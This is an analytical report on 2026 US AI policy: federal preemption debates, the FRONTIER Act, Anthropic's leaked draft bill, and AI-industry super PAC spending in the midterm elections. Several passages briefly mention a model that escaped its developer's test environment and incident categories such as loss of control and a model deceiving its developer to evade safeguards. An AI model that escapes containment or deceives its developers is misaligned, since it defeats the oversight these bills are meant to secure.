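The ban on penalizing developers for other people's conduct would have met the main complaint that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had made about SB 1047. A lobbyist whose clients include Andreessen Horowitz's management company welcomed the framework in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026). Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, countered that preemption, the industry's top priority, was the framework's only tough and binding provision.

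### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that combined preemption with substantive duties. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would still let them regulate how people and businesses use AI.

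Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's freeze on state laws would have overridden a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. According to *US Federal*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, the draft also required outside audits, which California's SB 53 does not.

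Federal law would therefore have been stricter than California's in some respects, but states could not have added their own rules on model development while the freeze lasted. Brad Carson, who also leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum into a federal maximum. He told CNBC that he could accept preemption under a comprehensive federal law, so he presumably did not consider this one comprehensive enough.

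Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that states had done far more than the draft to protect children. That criticism is less persuasive if the freeze exempted laws on the use of AI, though some critics thought it would reach further than its sponsors intended. Industry and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

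### How far apart the companies were

Six days after the draft appeared, Anthropic set stricter conditions for accepting preemption. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting* (2026) dates the company's statement to June 10. In the accompanying policy framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Congress should preempt state law only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic was proposing. These included independent evaluation of models, risk reports every six months, and a way to block or deter the release of dangerous models.

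Even then, Anthropic wanted Congress to override state law only on specific matters such as testing for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators and related reporting. It did not want courts to infer any broader preemption, or companies that complied with federal rules to gain immunity from state lawsuits.

A year earlier, Amodei had suggested that a transparency standard would be enough. Anthropic's explanation for the change, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, was that AI capabilities were about to improve rapidly and governance had to keep up. California and New York also now required much of the disclosure that Amodei had asked Congress for, so a federal transparency law would have added less than before. Anthropic may also have set conditions it knew Congress was unlikely to meet, which would let it oppose every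 actual preemption bill while supporting the idea in principle.

Although some parts of Anthropic's proposal were stricter than state law, it would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. If Congress adopted Anthropic's deadline and overrode state reporting rules, New York's shorter deadline would no longer apply.

By June 2026, OpenAI also supported preemption only as part of a comprehensive federal framework, so its position was closer to Anthropic's than to the one it had held in March 2025. Meta and Microsoft had backed a moratorium that came with no federal duties, though they might have accepted a national standard too. None of these companies defended the states' right to regulate AI as a matter of principle. Some Republican senators came closer, including Rick Scott of Florida, who wanted Congress to let states keep innovating.

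OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about the conditions for preemption, not the principle, so a federal law with audits and published safety frameworks might satisfy both. Liability would be harder to settle. Anthropic wanted to preserve state lawsuits even against companies that followed federal rules, while the White House wanted to stop states from penalizing developers for what others did with their models. OpenAI had sought liability protection in its 2025 submission and in Illinois.

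## The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed a federal requirement that outside auditors examine the largest AI companies. A month later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates who had often sided with Anthropic attacked it as weak. The two companies seemed to have swapped roles, though only partly, because OpenAI had endorsed just parts of the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic's draft was stricter than that bill in some respects.

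### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they released in June. In a statement, one sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, pointed to an advanced model that had escaped its developer's test environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

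The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the states use. It sorts their developers into three tiers, according to revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it by the time of release, and must report serious incidents to the Commerce Department.
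- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The evaluator is the main advance on state law. An annual auditor, like the one Illinois requires, checks whether a company kept its own promises, while the evaluator would also judge whether those promises were adequate. The bill defines adequacy as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. The evaluator would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months and recommend changes. The company would then have 14 days to explain its plans, and the evaluator would give an opinion on whether those plans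 were sufficient. The bill itself does not require the company to adopt the recommendations.

Commerce could license an evaluator only after finding it independent of the AI industry. It would have to revoke the license if models the evaluator had cleared proved inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem. Policy Gradients, a think tank's publication, praises this arrangement because it draws on the industry's specialists while the government sets the criteria. But each developer would choose its own evaluator, and nobody could sue a licensed evaluator over a catastrophe except for willful misconduct.

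Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if someone's life was in imminent danger. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around safeguards. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in because nobody was hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report it as a loss of control.

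The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional one. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Judges could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. In return, the bill would protect developers by barring all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way.

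States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI, and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers.

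This ban covers developers of every size, including those too small to have any federal duties, so a state could not fill the gap below the federal threshold. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If dangerous models became much cheaper to train, only Congress could respond.

### OpenAI's support and the Senate talks

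Chris Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable on September 15 that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the outside audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had never before backed a federal mandate of this kind. The new position required little new of OpenAI, which had already accepted annual audits in Illinois and wanted the single national standard that the FRONTIER Act offered. Supporting only parts of the bill left OpenAI free to oppose others, such as the emergency orders.

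Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear to have taken public positions on the bill. Their silence may mean little, since trade associations often speak for them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that one of these associations, CCIA, was not among the nine organizations whose praise Trahan's office published on July 28. CCIA had long asked Congress to override state AI laws, but this bill attached costly duties to the override.

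In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms, which Reuters learned from Senate aides and others. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning that they would have to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

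In mid-September the senators had not published any text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, while the FRONTIER Act leaves testing to private evaluators.

*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate talks. Anthropic was skeptical, as were Democrats and safety groups who feared that the industry would police itself. So OpenAI's support for the talks did not clearly mean that it supported stricter rules.

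In July, sources told Punchbowl that Anthropic's objections had put a nearly finished deal on the Senate bill on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose their models' risks to the public, which would have made the bill stricter. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, and removing that power would have weakened the bill. The leaked draft shows the same reluctance to give the department power over models.

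### What Anthropic proposed

The draft that Politico published on October 16 is 37 pages long and is marked as last edited on September 29. It never mentions Anthropic, so Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, treated its origin as unverified. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, soon confirmed that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and blanks or brackets in place of the penalties.

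The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington and prove its case there.

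| Provision | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Company size | Evaluators for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | $500 million revenue test |
| Outside evaluators | Need a license from Commerce | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
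| Frequency of evaluation | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
| Standards for evaluators and safety frameworks | Commerce sets minimum requirements | Commerce gets no power to set them |
| Evaluator finds an imminent risk | Tells Commerce within 72 hours | Tells Commerce within 72 hours |
| Harm that can justify blocking a model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
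| Who can block it | The secretary of commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Length of the first order | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| How the court treats Commerce's view | Defers to it unless the final order is arbitrary or unlawful | Gives it no deference |
| Blocking by other federal officials | Not allowed on catastrophic-risk grounds | Not allowed |
| State rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden |
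| State orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | No express ban | Banned |

The two bills have the same harm threshold, which drew much criticism, and most of the same preemption of state law. They differ mainly in who decides whether a model is too dangerous and in how much the government can demand of the evaluators whose reports would inform that decision.

### The critics

Shakeel Hashim, of the AI policy publication Transformer, made the fullest case against the draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and may leave the government less able to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

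Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that evaluators without licensing would compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". His objection is persuasive because a developer would choose and pay its evaluator. The draft bans payments that depend on the result, but a developer could still hire a more agreeable evaluator the next time. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers choose their evaluators, but a lenient evaluator could lose its license.

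Nathan Calvin of Encode said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noticed that it would require a court to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. A sensible judge would surely consider both, but the omission would give a developer's lawyers something to argue from.

Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder than under existing law to get a court order restricting a frontier model, since it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. It is hard to know how much would be lost, because no state had yet tried to suspend a model on those grounds and the draft would give Commerce a procedure designed for the purpose. But a state that distrusted the department's judgment would have no way to act on its own.

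Hashim also complained that the draft was too rigid. Commerce could never write standards for evaluators or define what counted as a safe model, and because the draft would override state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. He found this indefensible from Anthropic in particular, because its co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help within a year. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, similarly argued that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change with the technology.

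Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. The draft's computing threshold was also ten times lower, so it would have covered models that the House bill did not.

### Anthropic's reply

Cimino answered the critics within days. He said the draft turned Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language at lawmakers' request and left out some of what the company eventually wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length.

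He conceded the most on preemption. He wrote that Anthropic believed any override of state law should be narrow, and compared such an override to federal rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The draft preserved state common law on liability and left states free to protect children and whistleblowers. But he admitted that the wording was "not precise enough", and promised to revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. If the revision did that, a state could require the licensing that the federal draft lacked.

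Cimino conceded less on the power to block a model. He wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, and agreed that the burden of proof must not be so high that the government could never use the power. He also thought the power needed safeguards against abuse. He said Anthropic had taken the figures in the harm threshold from California law and was open to reconsidering them.

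Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was unconvinced. He argued that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. Even in the workplace, the government can get a temporary court order without warning the employer first. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterward, through a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court. He thought this mattered more because each company would pick its own evaluator, which would probably be the government's only source of information about what was happening inside the company.

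He also rejected the idea that this was merely a working draft. Lawmakers treat a bill that a company circulates as a statement of what the company wants, so a weak text lowers expectations for everything that follows. Cimino defended the draft by saying that some members of Congress would not pass any AI law unless it also limited regulation. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic asked for less than the FRONTIER Act, which already had three Republican sponsors and included licensed evaluators and a blocking power for the secretary of commerce.

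The backlash still had an effect. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes a company long known for promoting safety that was suddenly on the defensive. A company without that reputation might have ignored the complaints, but Anthropic promised changes within four days. This suggests that its public position limits what it can ask for in private, at least when the request leaks.

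### Fear of the government or commercial interest?

Hashim and Mowshowitz both suspect that Anthropic was protecting itself from an administration that had already acted against it, which fits the order of events. In June, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). The same month, an export order from the Commerce Department led the company to take its two newest models offline. By July, Anthropic was objecting to an injunction power for the department.

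Fear of unfair treatment would explain most of the draft's provisions on blocking. A company that expected it would want a judge to decide and to ignore the department's opinion. The same fear might also explain the unlicensed evaluators, because officials who could revoke an evaluator's license could pressure one that had cleared Anthropic's models. The FRONTIER Act would not have removed the danger of unfair treatment, because its 45-day provisional order would have let a hostile secretary take a product off the market before any court could consider an ordinary objection.

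But fear of this administration cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic distrusted regulators well before its quarrel with the Trump administration. In 2024 it asked California to drop a proposed AI agency and let companies decide the content of their safety protocols. Fear of the administration also makes the ban on state suspensions hard to explain, since no state had taken comparable action against Anthropic and the company had supported several state safety laws. Cimino said the draft would leave export controls in place. If so, it would not have prevented a repeat of the June order, although Politico's report that no other agency could suspend a model suggests broader protection.

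Commercial interest explains some of these features better. Lenient evaluators would make the law cheaper to comply with, and rules that only Congress could tighten would be predictable. A ban on state suspensions would remove a risk to sales in large markets. Anthropic was also weeks away from publishing its listing documents, and investors had reason to worry about any power to take its models offline. Mowshowitz thought the company's choices on blocking made it look as if it was putting business first.

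Yet a purely commercial draft would probably not have preserved state liability law or added duties on containment and automated research that would apply to Anthropic's own work. The low computing threshold is more ambiguous. It would have added little to Anthropic's own obligations, because its largest models would presumably be covered anyway, but it could have brought more of its competitors under the law.

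The two explanations overlap, because losing a product to a government order is a commercial loss whatever the reason for the order. Fear is the better explanation for putting a court in charge of blocking. It doesn't explain the rigid rules and the ban on state suspensions well, and it only partly explains why the draft omits licensing for evaluators. In June Anthropic had listed the licensing of evaluators among the areas where federal law should override state law, so it evidently expected someone in Washington to license them. A company worried mainly about Commerce could have proposed a more independent licensing body. Leaving out licensing altogether also spared Anthropic a demanding audit.

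### Trahan's change to floor preemption

On November 19 Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced its ban on state obligations with floor preemption, so stricter state laws would survive. In July she had promoted the bill as a single national standard, and the lead sponsor, Obernolte, had promised developers "clear rules of the road".

Broadband Breakfast doesn't give her reasons, but the midterm elections had just changed her bargaining position. Democrats had won a House majority that would take office in January, so she would soon have less need to trade preemption for Republican votes there. She would still need the support of the Senate and President Trump, who had spent a year trying to override state AI laws.

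The change matters more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, because a floor would let states keep adding the requirements that OpenAI wanted a federal law to end. Anthropic had set strict conditions for overriding state law, so it should find a floor easy to accept, although its own draft had asked for a broader override. CCIA and its members now have a reason to oppose the bill, because it would give them new federal duties without the single rulebook they had wanted in return, and OpenAI may have a reason to oppose it too.

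Trahan had not released the full revised text by November 29. For the original bill, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only a referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. In early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act's most contested clause was still under revision. Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

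## Super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections

While Congress debated the FRONTIER Act, executives, investors and employees of AI companies spent money to influence who would be elected to the next Congress. Most of the spending came from two networks of political committees, Leading the Future, which favored light rules, and Public First, which favored stricter ones. AI-focused super PACs had spent more than $70 million on congressional races by early November, and the side that spent more lost the most expensive of these races.

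### The two networks

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main organization | Leading the Future, a super PAC | Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Largest known donors | Greg and Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
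| Money raised | $125 million by early November 2026 | More than $80 million by the end of June 2026 |

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the investigative group Bellingcat, used federal filings to identify Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, as donors to Leading the Future. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $25 million, and Gage attributes another $25 million to the Brockmans. The remaining $50 million, roughly, presumably came from the firm or from further gifts by the same people.

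Leading the Future runs few ads itself. Koltai could see roughly $52 million leaving its account, including $20 million to Think Big and $20 million to American Mission.

Some of the network's money is harder to trace. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, according to a tracker in Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this violates federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

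### What Anthropic gave, and what its money could pay for

A second gift in July 2026 brought Anthropic's support for Public First Action to $40 million. Anthropic (2026) wrote at the time that the money from both gifts "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, observers at first widely expected the February gift to pay for ads supporting candidates who favored stronger safeguards. Anthropic's announcement mentioned public education, but Anthropic also wrote that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while officials made AI policy. Readers could easily have taken that as a promise to join the campaign.

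The public figures are consistent with the restriction. By June 30, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). That left about $60 million from other donors, which could have covered more than twice the $24.3 million that Koltai found the nonprofit had passed to its three super PACs. But outsiders cannot check how the group divides its money and do not know who most of the other donors are. Critics of Leading the Future often complain about hidden money, but the network that favors stricter regulation depends on it more.

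Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PACs, and his gift did not carry the restriction on the company's gifts (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Some Anthropic researchers also gave. The Brockmans gave at least 25 times as much as Amodei.

Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, an ordinary political action committee that can give directly to candidates. Its money comes from voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

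The industry's companies and executives gave directly to leaders of both parties. The tracker at Citation Needed lists $108,887 for the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, and $104,300 for the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Both held safe seats, so the donors probably wanted access or goodwill.

The usual totals exclude Meta's state super PACs, which the federal trackers do not cover, and Elon Musk's spending. Musk spent an estimated $474 million to keep Congress Republican, according to The Fulcrum's opinion article *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026). That is about six times what all the AI super PACs spent. Musk controls a frontier developer, but there is little sign that AI policy was his main reason for spending the money.

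### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC network that cryptocurrency companies and investors built for the 2024 elections. The two networks share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's tracker. As Sledge describes the strategy, an industry raises a very large fund, uses some of it to punish candidates who want to regulate the industry, and gives money to friendly candidates in both parties.

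Crypto super PACs spent about $133 million on 67 House and Senate seats in 2024, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). A CNBC report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office gives a figure of $200 million for Fairshake alone. The largest target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and crypto skeptic who lost his Senate seat after the industry spent $40 million on the race. Fairshake took credit for his defeat almost immediately.

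White argues that much of the network's influence comes from lawmakers' fear of becoming its next target. If a threat works, the group does not have to spend the money to carry it out. Fairshake also advertised a 91 percent win rate for 2024, which it achieved partly by giving modest sums to candidates who were going to win anyway, a strategy White calls "back the winners."

Fairshake's strategy was harder to use in AI. Crypto companies wanted broadly the same law, so a legislator whom Fairshake attacked had no equally rich crypto donor to turn to. In AI, a legislator whom Leading the Future attacked could hope for help from Public First. The split among AI developers therefore weakened the threat of attack, which was one of the clearest ways it benefited politicians.

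Fairshake did badly in 2026. It supported winners in 86 of 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Brown returned to the Senate despite $64 million in crypto spending against him. In September, the Senate had already voted against advancing the industry's main bill, the Clarity Act, because of Democratic opposition (Lang and Price, 2026, *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*).

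### New York's 12th district

Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Alex Bores, the state assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, as the crypto super PAC Fairshake had done with Sherrod Brown in 2024. Bores was running for Congress in a district where the Democratic primary in June would in effect decide the election.

Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores. Estimates of what his supporters spent vary with the groups counted. Sledge puts combined spending by Leading the Future and Public First at $21.3 million, which implies about $13 million from Public First, while Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026), using White's tracker, counts nearly $19 million from three AI-focused groups that supported Bores. On that count, AI money in the race totaled about $27 million.

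Public First's allies included You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, which Gage says drew money from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Some OpenAI employees were therefore giving to an ally of Public First, whose network opposed the network of OpenAI's president.

Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, although by any of these counts his supporters spent at least one and a half times as much as Leading the Future did. His defeat is not evidence that the attacks worked, because they also made him much better known and may have won him votes. Much of the two sides' spending probably canceled out, as in the contest models that economists use.

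Leading the Future did not gain an ally in Congress from the race, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. But it may have sent a warning to other legislators. A legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that it could bring $8 million in attack ads, but also more than that in support.

Bores argued after losing that the race had moved AI from a minor issue to the forefront of politics. The pro-regulation side had outspent its opponents. Kovacevich, of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that the pro-regulation side had wanted to be able to say it elected a vocal champion of AI regulation.

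Public First Action reported raising $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary, and attributed the surge to a backlash against attacks on candidates who favored regulation. This is the group's own explanation, though the timing is consistent with it. If it is right, the backlash brought in more than twice what Leading the Future had spent to defeat the candidate.

### Why the ads rarely mentioned AI

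Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns from the midterms and found that ads funded by the two networks often did not mention AI. Leading the Future paid for a Think Big ad in Utah that told voters the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA" and an American Mission ad in Texas that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

Public First did much the same. Also in Texas, Defending Our Values ran ads for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, while Jobs and Democracy ran ads for the Democrat Colin Allred. The network's ads praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience. In the Illinois primaries in March, ads and fliers funded by the AI and crypto industries only occasionally referred to either industry, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

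Voters' distrust of AI could explain why Leading the Future, which wants light rules, talked about other subjects. It explains Public First's choice much less well, because that group's demand for stricter rules was popular and it could have campaigned on it.

A better explanation for both is that few people pick a candidate because of AI regulation. A group that wants an ally in Congress will run whatever ad it thinks will help that candidate win. Millions of people saw these ads, but the networks were mainly courting the candidates, since the winner will know who paid even if most voters don't. Separate committees for each party also let donors pay for contradictory messages without putting the same name on both.

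Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that supports Republicans and is allied with Leading the Future, bought an ad in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. The candidate the group supported, Senator Roger Marshall, lost.

Candidates were much more outspoken. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired ads attacking technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

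### Groups that ran against AI money

Two other super PACs made the industry's spending itself an issue. Guardrails Alliance raised money from AI industry employees and two organizations of teachers and professors. According to Gage, it told TechCrunch that its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic". The leaders of the other, Tomorrow Together, were Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

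In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and she lost (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

Gage credits the two groups with a perfect record, because all six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails Alliance's lost in November. Jon Husted, whom Brown beat in Ohio, is on both lists, so the record covers ten people. Nine of them were Republicans in a terrible year for the party, and Gage warns that the groups' influence is hard to separate from the national swing.

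The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. A swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat, so it is the best evidence that Guardrails Alliance made a difference, though it is only one race.

### The results in November

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate and flipped more than 40 House seats, according to *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028* (Hallas, 2026). Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

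The network's largest spending on a competitive race supported Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, with estimates ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, in one of the biggest surprises of election night.

Gage names 13 candidates in describing how the two networks did:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
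| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida 25th) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1st) |
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7th), Scott Wiener (California 11th) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida 25th), Alex Mealer (Texas 9th) |

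All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so 12 of the 13 results could have been predicted from the candidates' parties alone. The network that had supported each candidate was a much weaker predictor.

In Florida's 25th district, the two networks supported opposing candidates, each from the party that network was less expected to back. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Singer. Moskowitz won, which gave Leading the Future one win outside a safe seat, although it lost every race Gage counts as competitive.

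Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. It gained some notable allies, including Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who will now be able to write federal law. But the network had tried to build support for AI safety in both parties, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. In Alabama, it spent $960,000 to help Marques win his primary, but he then lost in a district redrawn to favor Republicans.

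### Data centers and the exit poll

AI companies did worse on local ballot measures about data centers than in races between candidates. Nearly 20 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to the city charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, placed conditions on large developers seeking tax breaks.

Measures usually reach the ballot where people are already unhappy, so these towns were not a random sample. But the result matches wider opinion. Seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their own community, according to a May Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The votes also went against data centers, which OpenAI and Anthropic both need, whatever they think about safety laws.

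AI's effect on votes for candidates is less clear. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

The two results are probably compatible, because a voter can call several issues major factors but only one the main reason for a vote. Buchanan's respondents also wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies, along with health insurers and drug makers. So voters seem to have wanted tougher treatment of AI companies without choosing their representatives on that basis.

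Newsweek offered different evidence, using its own scores of how strongly each member of Congress favored AI. It counted 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI boosters. That count alone doesn't show that favoring AI led to their defeat, because Republicans on average scored much higher than Democrats on support for data centers, and most of the incumbents who lost were Republicans. Unless the Republicans who kept their seats were noticeably less favorable toward AI, the scores mostly reflect the party's losses.

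### What the totals count

Published figures for AI election spending differ mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Counted up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $72.3 million | Spending for or against federal candidates by AI-focused super PACs, from Transformer's tracker | November 6, 2026 |
| $79 million | The same kind of spending, on 68 House and Senate seats, from White's tracker | November 3, 2026 |
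| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits | September 2026 |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and crypto super PACs together | November 3, 2026 |

The first two figures measure nearly the same thing and probably differ because the trackers classify some committees differently. Neither includes anything first disclosed in the post-election reports due on December 3.

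Gage divides the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from groups favoring light regulation and $44.4 million from groups favoring safeguards or attacking the industry. The stricter side therefore spent more on candidates, although Leading the Future usually got more attention as the industry's political fund. Money for Bores accounts for a good part of the difference.

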